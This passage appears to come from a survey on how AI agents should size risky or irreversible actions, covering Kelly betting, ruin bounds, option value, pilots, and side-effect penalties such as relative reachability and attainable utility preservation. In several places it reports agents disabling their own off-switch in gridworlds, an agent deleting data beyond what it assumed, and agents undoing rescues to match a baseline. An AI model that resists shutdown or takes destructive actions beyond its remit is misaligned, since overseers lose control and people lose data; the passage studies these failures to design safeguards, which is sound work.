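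The floor also depends on the unknown rate staying the same. *A ruin model with a resampled environment* (Constantinescu, Delsing and colleagues, 2019) derives a version of Lundberg's bound for an insurer whose conditions change at random times. Bad periods end, so a reserve can outlast them if business is profitable on average. A permanent mistake about an agent's accident rate doesn't average out. The agent has to notice the mistake and stop, which it can do only if each action is small enough to leave time to learn.

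Uncertainty from limited data has a similar effect on a single large loss. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, consider an insurer that estimates its losses from n past observations and holds enough capital to cover all but a share ε of them. For exponentially distributed losses, the true chance that the next loss exceeds the capital is

[1 + (1/n) ln(1/ε)]^(−n)

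European rules require insurers to keep their chance of failure to at most 0.5% a year. An insurer that aims for exactly 0.5% using ten observations will actually fail 1.4% of the time. To meet the limit, it has to aim for 0.1%.

Gerrard and Tsanakas offer two corrections, either of which brings the failure rate back to the target. The regulator can set a stricter target when there is less data, or the insurer can use a Bayesian forecast of losses, which gives more weight to extreme ones. With ten past losses averaging $1,000, the corrected reserve for a 0.5% failure rate is about $7,000 instead of $5,300. That is a modest increase for the added reliability, but the calculation assumes that the insurer knows the shape of the loss distribution. An agent can't safely assume this about its own mistakes, because ten small losses are no evidence that the eleventh will come from the same distribution.

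### Actions that could lose everything

Proportional staking doesn't protect an agent from actions that could lose its whole reserve. If each action carries a 0.1% chance of total loss and the failures are independent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 actions. To keep the chance of ruin over 1,000 actions to 1%, the risk per action can be at most about 0.001%.

A clean record can't establish a risk that low unless it is very long. After 300 actions without a disaster, the agent can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1% per action. At a 1% risk, it would have a 95% chance of ruin within the next 300 actions. Confirming a risk of 0.001% with the same confidence from the record alone would take about 300,000 actions without a disaster.

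Even a small chance of total loss should greatly reduce a stake that otherwise looks safe. *Why fractional Kelly?* gives the example of a stock with a 60% chance of rising by 25% and a 40% chance of falling by 25%. The Kelly stake is 80% of the bettor's wealth. Adding a 1% chance that the stock becomes worthless reduces the stake to about 46% in the post's simulation, or 49% by exact calculation.

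Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) argue in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* that this sensitivity can go too far. They consider a bet that almost always returns a profit equal to the stake but very rarely loses 100 times the stake. The Kelly stake is always below 1% of the account, however rare the loss. If the loss happens one time in 1,000, it has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 past results. A bettor who works from that sample would probably see only wins and conclude that they should stake everything.

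The Kelly rule's cautious answer seems right in this example. A bettor who stakes everything after 50 wins has a 63% chance of hitting the loss within 1,000 bets, and that loss would leave them owing 99 times their stake, even before counting any growth in the account. An agent that has run the same destructive command 50 times without trouble is in a similar position.

Their other example is a better argument against the rule. If a bet's return follows a normal distribution, a loss of any size is possible, so any stake could wipe out the bettor and the Kelly stake is zero, even if the average return is four times the standard deviation. On such a bet, staking half the account would wipe it out about once in a billion bets. When Hsieh and colleagues drew a million random results from that distribution and treated them as the full set of possibilities, the best stake was about 90% of the account.

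An agent can imagine an unbounded loss, such as a lawsuit over an email, from almost any action. If it applied the Kelly formula strictly, it would never act. The principal can avoid this by choosing a chance of ruin they are willing to accept. They can also limit the loss directly, for example with a liability cap in a contract, which is better where possible because nobody has to estimate a one-in-a-billion risk.

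### Adding the limit to the Kelly calculation

The drawdown formula gives the right fraction of the Kelly bet when there is one kind of bet. An agent that divides its reserve among many bets could do better by changing the mix of bets instead of shrinking them all by the same proportion.

Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, look for the bets that maximise log growth while keeping the chance of ever falling below a share α of the starting wealth under β. This is hard to calculate directly, so they replace the limit with a stricter one that ordinary optimisation software can handle:

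average of (growth factor)^(−λ) ≤ 1, where λ = ln β/ln α

The growth factor is what one round multiplies the bettor's wealth by. Any set of bets that meets this condition also meets the original limit, by the same reasoning as Lundberg's inequality. The condition also limits the chance of every other drawdown. If the original limit is a 10% chance of falling below 70% of starting wealth, λ is 6.46, so the chance of losing half is at most 1.1%.

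With a single two-outcome bet, the stake is always full Kelly or a fraction of it. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, this limit gives a stake of 5.4% of the reserve, a little over quarter Kelly.

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes. They simulated 100 rounds of betting 10,000 times.

| Method | Log growth per round | Chance of falling below 70% of the start |
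|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 6.2% | 39.7% |
| Risk-constrained, guaranteed below 10% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Risk-constrained, adjusted to about 10% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Fractional Kelly with about the same risk | 3.5% | 10% |

The guarantee was somewhat stricter than necessary. At equal risk, money grew about a third faster under the constrained method than under fractional Kelly. Full Kelly had concentrated the money on one bet, while the constrained method spread more of it across others. In a second test, with returns like those of a share portfolio, fractional Kelly did essentially as well as the constrained method, so the extra calculation is worthwhile only for some sets of bets.

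The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, and the simulations used the true ones. If the coin actually lands heads 55% of the time, the 5.4% stake is more than half Kelly, and the chance of falling below 70% of the starting amount is about 38% instead of 10%.

Distributionally robust Kelly addresses this by considering a range of possible probabilities. *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling* (Sun and Boyd, 2018) shows how to choose the bets with the highest worst-case growth rate across all the probability distributions the bettor considers possible. For a single bet, this means staking the full Kelly amount for the lowest plausible chance of winning. At even odds, an agent that puts the chance of heads between 55% and 65% stakes 10% of its reserve, and one whose range includes 50% stakes nothing.

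Sun and Boyd's example is a race with 20 horses, in which gamblers bet on a horse to finish first or second. Every probability could be wrong by up to 26% of its value. Kelly betting grew a gambler's wealth by 4.3% a round if the original probabilities were right but shrank it by 2.2% in the worst case. Robust betting grew it by 2.2% and 0.7% in the same two cases, so it gave up about half the growth under the original probabilities to keep growth positive across the whole range. Sun and Boyd chose a range wide enough to make Kelly betting lose money, so the example is weak evidence of how often a real bettor would need this protection.

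A developer can combine the two methods by applying the drawdown limit at the lowest plausible odds. For the coin with a 55% to 65% chance of heads, this gives a stake of about 2.7% of the reserve. The developer shouldn't also shrink the estimate for the same uncertainty. Choosing the range is hard because it must be wide enough to include the cases that cause ruin without ruling out every bet.

### The ruin argument for precaution

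Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that for some actions no chance of ruin is acceptable. A person who takes a tiny risk of ruin and survives has the same reason to take it again, and with enough repetitions ruin is practically certain. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

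They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails here. Permanent destruction causes harm for all future time, so they count its cost as infinite, and no finite benefit can make up for even a small chance of it. A record of past safety is not enough to justify the action, because the first evidence of ruin comes too late to prevent it. Those proposing the action should therefore have to show that it is safe, and doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution.

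Taleb and colleagues report that critics fear this principle would be used too widely and would prevent reasonable risks. In response, they restrict it to harm that is irreversible and could spread through a whole system, such as the global environment. They would apply it to genetically modified crops, which they say can spread uncontrollably, but would use ordinary risk management for small amounts of nuclear power, since an accident would do local damage. They leave an individual's decision whether to "bet the farm" to personal preference. By their definition, ordinary risk management would also cover an agent that might bankrupt one company.

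The repetition argument is sound for an agent that keeps taking the same risk, but weaker for a single action or when the risk falls with experience. If the first action carries a 0.1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 0.2% however many actions follow.

If ruin is treated as infinitely bad, the analysis, like the Kelly rule, also cannot choose between acting and refusing to act when both could end in ruin, although an agent could still pick the option with the lower chance of catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks, such as those from natural variation, as practically zero, but this means they too are using a tolerated probability. The remaining disagreement is about how low that probability should be, and whether anyone can estimate such small risks well enough to apply it. Their doubts about estimation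 are the most persuasive part of the argument.

### Decisions close to ruin

A cap on the chance of ruin should also account for how an agent behaves when its reserve is nearly gone. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) calculates the best policy for a risk-neutral agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky action until its reserve runs out. Future gains count for slightly less than present ones, and running out carries a penalty.

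In one example, the safe action adds 1 to the reserve, while the risky action adds 24 with 65% probability and otherwise loses 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but the agent plays safe whenever its reserve is 30 or less, because one loss would end the game. It gives up some immediate profit to protect future profits, even though it isn't designed to avoid risk for its own sake.

The result reverses when the business is failing. In another example, the safe action loses 16, while the risky action gains 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent takes the safe action when its reserve is large but gambles when its reserve is 16 or less, because the safe action would then ruin it at once, while a win would let it survive longer. Chen found that the agent gambled when it was closest to ruin in all 69 declining cases tested. A simple learning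 program that was not told the odds learned much the same behaviour in both examples.

An agent with a shrinking budget and a large penalty for running out may therefore take its biggest risks just before the money is gone. In Chen's model this is unavoidable, because the agent has to choose between two actions that both lose money on average. In practice, an agent can usually stop and return what is left to its principal. Its developer should let it stop, and make sure that it does better by returning a small remainder than by gambling it.

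## Waiting, splitting and testing before committing

The sizing rules so far assume that the agent must take or decline an action now, but often it can wait. If it will know more tomorrow, the best size today may be much smaller than the Kelly stake, or even zero.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose an agent can irrecoverably spend 100 on something that will be worth either 250 or nothing, with equal chance. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 250 − 100 = 25 on average. If the agent waits one period, it will learn the value and can spend the 100 only if the value is 250. A gain next period counts for 0.9 of the same gain today, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (250 − 100) = 67.5 on average.

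Waiting reduces any gain by a tenth, but it saves the agent the 100 whenever the purchase would have been worthless. It is still the better choice even if next period's news is right only 65% of the time, or if there is a 60% chance that the offer will disappear before then. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. With a one-in-four chance of 500 instead of an even chance of 250, acting now is still worth 25, but waiting is worth 90.

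The agent has a reason to wait only because it cannot get its money back. If the seller gave a full refund next period, buying now and returning the purchase if it failed would be worth 70, slightly more than waiting. Buying now would be as good as waiting only if the refund covered at least 94% of the price.

The example assumes that the agent cares only about its average gain. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its reserve has a stronger reason to wait. With a reserve of 200, buying now would lower that expected logarithm, while buying after good news carries no risk.

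This is consistent with Ferguson's result that a logarithmic bettor can ignore future bets when sizing the current one, because in that setting today's bet does not affect which bets the gambler can make tomorrow. Here, an agent that buys today gives up the chance to make the same purchase tomorrow with better information.

### The irreversibility effect

The prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back from an action that cannot be undone. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher gave the classic statement of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

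The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the argument with a forest that its owner could convert to farmland. The owner can predict the value of the crops fairly well, but not the value of the forest's species. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares converting the forest now with preserving it forever. But an owner who preserves the forest this year can still convert it next year, whereas conversion can't be undone. The ordinary comparison therefore undervalues preservation, and conversion should face a stricter test.

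*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains the difference between two common measures of what waiting adds. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example, waiting is worth 67.5 with learning and 22.5 without it, so the quasi-option value is 67.5 − 22.5 = 45. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's measure is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 67.5 − 25 = 42.5. The two measures differ by 2.5, which is the value lost to the delay itself.

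*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) treats the chance to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be permanently either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300, and waiting a year to see the price is worth $386. A firm that builds now gives up the $386 option, so the factory's true cost is $1,186, more than the $1,100 its output is worth. The firm should build now only if the factory costs less than $642.

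Pindyck also shows that hedging does not remove the reason to wait. A firm could use futures to protect itself against a fall in the widget price, but building now would still be worth only $300. Similarly, insurance can spread the cost of an agent's bad contract, but the money is still wasted.

Option value can matter less than valuing the basic benefits correctly. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified preserving more forest, but had much less effect than how the researchers valued the forest's ordinary benefits. An agent should likewise start with a sound estimate of the residual loss.

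### When the prospect of learning does not reduce today's action

When a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information later never turns a decision to wait into a decision to commit. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof. Later information is useless to someone who has already committed, so improving it raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of committing unchanged. This result covers an agent that can only delete a database or leave it alone.

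When the size of the action can vary, the effect of expecting to learn more depends on the problem. In one of Epstein's models, a producer can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one. The more the producer expects to learn in between, the less it orders early. An agent choosing between a discounted three-year contract and a more expensive monthly one is in a similar position.

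In another model, a saver decides how much to spend before learning what return the savings will earn. The prospect of learning gives the saver a reason to spend less now, because spending is irreversible, but also a reason to spend more, because investing more wisely later reduces the need to save now. For a saver with logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel out. A more risk-averse saver spends more today because information is coming, and a less risk-averse one spends less.

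Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find the same division for a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the harm depends on total use over time. An agent might face a similar problem when sending a series of marketing emails that could damage a company's reputation. If the company will soon learn how much damage the emails do, it can adjust later, so it has less to worry about today. But it will also send many more if the news is good, which makes its future exposure to the risk less predictable and gives it a reason to be careful now.

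Which effect is stronger depends on the principal's preferences. Prudence measures how strongly a riskier future makes someone save today, and risk aversion measures how strongly they dislike risk. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning reduces today's use only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For someone whose attitude to proportional gains and losses is the same at every level of wealth, this condition requires being less risk-averse than a bettor with logarithmic utility.

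Gollier and colleagues then add a limit on undoing earlier use, so that nobody can remove the toxic product faster than it decays. With this limit, a logarithmic decision-maker in their simulations uses less today if the coming information is good enough, because that information might reveal a need to undo more than is possible. For someone twice as risk-averse, who would bet about half the Kelly stake, better information sometimes lowers today's use and sometimes raises it. An agent with such a principal therefore cannot assume that expecting to learn more is always a reason to do less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies a condition under which better information more dependably lowers today's use, namely that information is worth more to someone who has kept more options open.

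### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Delay can also close off options. Pindyck gives the examples of a patent about to expire and a market with room for only one firm, where a competitor may enter first. The OECD notes that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, because governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, and they can't go back and prevent the warming that happens while they wait. Doctors often treat a suspected severe infection before laboratory results arrive, because the patient could die in the meantime.

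In such cases the agent has to include the loss from waiting in the comparison. If a one-period delay in the first example had a 50% chance of causing some other loss of 100, waiting would be worth about 67.5 − 45 = 22.5, and the agent should act now. The agent also has no reason to wait when no useful information is coming.

### Splitting an action into pieces

An agent that cannot learn by waiting may be able to learn by acting on a small scale. Suppose it can divide the purchase into ten pieces, each costing 10 and worth either 25 or nothing. All ten depend on the same unknown fact, so they all succeed or all fail.

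| Plan | Average value | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Buy all ten now | 25 | 100 |
| Buy one each period without checking the results | 16 | 100 |
| Buy one now, and the other nine next period if it succeeds | 63 | 10 |
| Wait for the answer, then buy all ten if it is good | 67.5 | 0 |

Splitting a purchase without checking is worse than buying everything at once. It delays the gains, and if every piece relies on the same wrong estimate, the agent can lose just as much. Splitting helps here only if the agent learns from each piece before going on to the next.

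A pilot can be worth running even when the full action looks unprofitable. If each piece were worth only 15 or nothing, buying all ten would lose 25 on average, and the Kelly stake would be zero. But buying one piece and continuing only if it succeeded would gain about 18 on average. A rule based only on the next bet would undervalue a pilot, because much of a pilot's value comes from improving later decisions.

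When an action is split into pieces, an AI agent may not learn enough from one piece before starting the next. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had language-model agents choose 50 times between two other agents to do a task, one of them better than the other. In many runs they settled on one within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, even when it was the worse one. A standard exploration algorithm usually tried both and then mostly chose the better one. A developer who relies on splitting should therefore have ordinary software pause the agent after each piece until the result passes a check.

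There is little direct evidence on how well agents would carry out such checks themselves. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 benchmarks for agents and robots and found that only five explicitly assessed whether a system could anticipate an action's effects, and only three whether it could verify the outcome.

### What a pilot can miss

A small pilot, like any short clean record, can easily miss a rare failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it never did so during the test. They then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous queries to estimate the risk from the most dangerous query likely to appear in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within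 a factor of ten of the true risk.

That is useful for finding problems before a release, but a tenfold error is large when the possible loss is severe. The earlier action, which could gain 1% of the reserve or lose 60%, is acceptable at a failure rate of 0.5% but not at 5%. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones.

Some failures appear only when the action is large. Emailing ten customers will not show whether emailing 100,000 would trigger spam filters, and deleting one server will not show whether the remaining servers could handle the traffic if ten were deleted. An agent should increase the size in stages and treat each stage as evidence about actions of roughly that size.

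### Paying for information

An agent should pay for information only if some possible answer would change what it does, and the improvement would be worth more than the information costs. In one example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model chose among 14 options and paid for each one it inspected. It found the best option early but inspected all 14, spending 134 to get an option worth about 93. After training, it stopped after eight inspections, chose the same option and finished 66 ahead.

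*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests whether a language model makes this trade-off better when it is given explicit probabilities. The method estimates the probabilities separately and gives them to the model along with the costs. The model then decides whether to investigate further or commit.

The simplest test had three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model, Qwen3-8B, could guess a box or look inside one first, and each look reduced the prize by a known proportion. It followed the best strategy in 23% of 100 games when it wasn't told how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94% when it was. Part of that gap is expected, because no player could find the best strategy without knowing the odds. But the model also needed to reason about the odds, since it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time when it was given them with its step-by-step reasoning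 switched off.

In one game, the chances that each of three boxes was the right one were 4%, 68% and 28%, and each look inside a box reduced the prize by 80%. The best move was to guess the second box immediately. With reasoning switched off, the model looked in the first box, then the second, and then guessed the third, when the prize was down to 4% of its original value.

The next test used 1,000 factual questions, which the model could answer from memory or after one search that reduced its score. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and rescaled those ratings using its past results, which cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Given the corrected probabilities, the model searched less when the deduction for searching was larger. Its average score after deductions rose slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

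In the third test, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It could check details of the format first or run the code to see whether it worked, and each action carried a penalty. A small separate program used the file's name to estimate probabilities for the format. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not by itself teach the model to weigh the penalties. The model always checked first, even when the penalty for running the code was small. A model trained with the probabilities adapted to the penalties and scored 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the model trained without them.

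The benefit depended on the quality of the probabilities. When Ding and colleagues made the program's predictions less accurate, the score fell to 0.251, below that of the model trained without them. When they made the program 95% confident in wrong answers, it fell to 0.203. An overconfident estimate can therefore be worse than no estimate. A wrong answer in these tasks earned nothing but did not reduce a reserve, so no loss was irreversible. The results are evidence about when an agent should stop investigating, and only indirectly about how much it should risk.

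Inspecting something can remove an option, as when a laboratory test uses up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models notice this. In its puzzles, the player can travel back in time to change an event but cannot change anything it has already read about. In one puzzle, looking at a photo before travelling cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of games, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in only 4%. The first three played well when reading was harmless and usually recognised afterwards what they could no longer change, so they understood the rule but didn't apply it before reading. A warning under every record that reading it could make some changes impossible reduced their harmful reads to 6% or less, while one general warning removed only a third to a half. Zhang suggests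 that developers of real agents might do better to put such warnings in each tool's description than in the general instructions, but has not tested this.

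## Penalising side effects and limiting optimisation

All the rules so far depend on an estimate of what an action could destroy, and that estimate can leave something out because nobody told the agent that it mattered. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed two kinds of safeguard against this. An impact penalty lowers the score of an action that changes the world more than a safe default would. A quantilizer limits how hard the agent searches for the highest-scoring action. Both designs limit how far an agent acts on its own estimates, although their inventors did not have bet sizing in mind.

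### Measuring a side effect

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that would break a vase by taking the shortest route across a room with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the damage to the vase is avoidable. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues deduct a penalty from the agent's reward instead. Making the omelette is still worthwhile after the penalty, but breaking the vase to save a few steps is not.

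The simplest penalty measures how hard it has become to return to a baseline state, such as the starting state. It reaches its maximum as soon as returning is impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking 99 more. Relative reachability solves this by measuring how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

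R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s, slightly lower for each step needed to get there, and 0 if the agent cannot reach s. The agent is penalised for states that have become harder to reach but gets no credit for those that have become easier to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a crate blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the crate into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the crate sideways and could later push it back, but it would then be on the other side of the crate. The agent therefore can't restore the starting state exactly after either push, so the simple penalty gives the maximum penalty to both, and the agent takes the shortest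 route. Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more, and the agent takes the longer route.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. It scores an action a as

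R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / ΣQᵢ(∅)

R(a) is the ordinary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a and then pursued only auxiliary goal i. The numerator sums how much the action changes these totals compared with doing nothing, and the denominator sums the totals after doing nothing. The fraction therefore resembles a stake measured as a share of a reserve, where the reserve is the agent's future possibilities. The designer chooses the penalty weight, λ.

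The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many random goals will often protect something its designer forgot to mention.

Suppose the agent in the crate game has three auxiliary goals and could collect 10 points on each after doing nothing. These numbers are invented, but λ is 0.67, as in most of the experiments by Turner and colleagues.

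- Pushing the crate sideways leaves totals of 10, 9 and 10. The change is 1 out of 30, so the penalty is 0.67 × 1/30, or about 0.02.
- Pushing it into the corner leaves 10, 4 and 5. The change is 11 out of 30, and the penalty is about 0.25.
- Entering the goal pays a reward of 1 but ends the game, so the agent can collect nothing more on any auxiliary goal. The fraction is 1, the penalty is 0.67, and the agent keeps 0.33.

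The longer route earns 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.31 and the shortcut earns 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08, so the agent takes the longer route. If the shortcut were the only route, the agent would still take it, because 0.08 is more than zero.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds. Depending on the gridworld, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet on its way to a worker.

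| Method | Side effects it failed to avoid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agent | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |
| AUP that looks one step ahead | Off-switch |
| AUP that plans several steps ahead | None |

The agents had 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which did not affect its score. The only auxiliary goal was a number that a neural network had learned to use as a summary of the screen.

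| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy version) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The higher rewards are surprising, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also helped the agent learn. These agents played levels they had trained on, but in a separate test with new levels every time, agents trained with AUP still caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty.

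Impact penalties have not been applied far beyond such games. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) attributes this to the need to observe the state of the environment, which is impractical for an agent working in the open world.

### Why a proportional penalty gives all or nothing

The penalty weight works as a threshold. Entering the goal in the crate game earns 1 − λ, so the agent finishes the game if λ is below 1 and never finishes it if λ is above 1. The same happens when an agent can choose the size f of an action and both the gain and the penalty grow in proportion to it:

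score = gain × f − λ × penalty × f = (gain − λ × penalty) × f

With a penalty of λf on staking a fraction f of its reserve, an agent does best to stake as much as possible if its edge is greater than λ, and nothing if its edge is smaller. The coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives an edge of 0.2, so the agent stakes its whole reserve at λ = 0.19 and nothing at λ = 0.21.

An intermediate stake is best only if the penalty grows faster than the gain. The small-edge approximation to the Kelly rule meets this condition because it subtracts a term in f². With a penalty of λf²/2, the best stake on the coin is 0.2/λ, which is the Kelly stake at λ = 1, half Kelly at λ = 2 and quarter Kelly at λ = 4. Setting λ 10% too low makes the stake 11% too large. Under the proportional penalty, the same mistake can change the best stake from nothing to everything.

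Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high penalty weight, λ, and lower it until the agent becomes useful, which is safer than starting low. But if the penalty is proportional to the action's size, the agent may go straight from refusing an action to taking it at full size. In SafeLife, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

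AUP also caps the penalty for any loss at λ, which is the penalty for losing every future possibility. An agent with λ = 0.67 will therefore give up everything it could ever do for a reward of 0.68, whereas a logarithmic bettor would refuse however large the reward. The cap is harmless in a game that ends at the goal, but it's a poor rule for an agent acting on a company's only database.

A penalty on the square of the stake has its own loophole if it applies to each action separately. Ten stakes of 2% incur only a tenth of the penalty on one stake of 20%, although the agent can lose just as much if all ten depend on the same assumption. The penalty should therefore apply to the total at risk from any one mistake.

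### Choosing the baseline

A badly chosen baseline can give the agent new reasons to interfere. In another gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent with a relative reachability penalty takes the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. SafeLife agents penalised for any difference from the starting state had a similar problem. When yellow cells kept appearing, they wandered about and usually earned no reward, although this simple penalty prevented side effects better than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself.

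The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. But in the gridworld where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt, the vase would have broken without the agent. The agent rescues it, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to make the world match the baseline again.

Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. For example, a vase placed on a moving belt is still intact one step later. The remedy is to simulate several steps after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle in both cases, and compare the results.

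Comparing outcomes only one step ahead can give a much smaller change than simulating further. Suppose an auxiliary goal pays one point for each step the agent stays switched on, and staying on forever is worth 250 points after discounting. The agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the one-step comparison gives a change of only one point. In a longer simulation, the comparison is between an agent that is still running and one that is off, which gives a change of 250 points.

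AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that stays on can do more than one that has been switched off. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also prevent useful changes.

Doing nothing is not always a safe default either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car if its actions were compared with that baseline. Stopping can also be unsafe for an agent halfway through moving a database, if it would leave some records in each place. The baseline there should be to restore the original or finish the move, and someone has to decide which before the agent starts.

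*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) judges the deployment of an agent as a whole against a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Any result below the baseline is harmful. Since even a broken vase puts the result below it, the paper adds a much lower reference point, the value of a world unrelated to what people want. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far the result falls from the baseline toward that point. This resembles measuring a stake as a share of the reserve, with the benefits of past human effort as the reserve. The definition is meant for theoretical work, and an agent about to delete a storage volume would have no practical way to calculate either value.

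### Penalties based on fallible predictions

The AUP formula uses the true values of Qᵢ, but in practice the agent has to learn them. Random errors make harmless actions look harmful, because the formula counts a difference in either direction as impact. If each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation σ, an action that changes nothing still incurs an average penalty of about 1.13σ per auxiliary goal, before scaling. In SafeLife, more complicated auxiliary goals were harder to learn, and agents that used them usually caused more side effects.

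An impact penalty can cover kinds of loss that nobody listed, but it still relies on predictions of loss, and gaps in the agent's knowledge make harmful actions look harmless. By its own account, the PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. Given that guess, it would have predicted almost no change in what anyone could do afterwards, so the penalty would have been close to zero. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that chooses the action with the best score after the penalty also tends to choose one whose harm it has underestimated.

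### Tuning the weight from observed losses

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the learned totals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple safety checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The penalty is the absolute difference between these two scores, summed over all overseers, and the agent takes the action that maximises utility − λ × penalty. The overseers don't need to agree on the best action, as long as their scores for a dangerous action differ noticeably from their scores for the baseline.

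The weight changes after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the developer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 5%, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each action without a loss lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen actions without a loss therefore cancel one loss of 1, so λ stays level when the agent incurs such a loss on one action in 20. The update comes from conformal decision theory, a method for adjusting how cautious a rule is so that its average loss stays near or below a target, even if conditions change.

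Adding up the updates over T actions shows why this works:

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηT)

The average can stay above the target only if λ keeps rising, and the threshold effect prevents that. The agent prefers the baseline to an action once λ exceeds the action's utility advantage divided by its penalty. When λ is above the highest such ratio, the agent always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati assume that this action never causes a loss, so λ falls again. The second term in the formula can therefore exceed zero only by an amount that shrinks toward zero as T grows.

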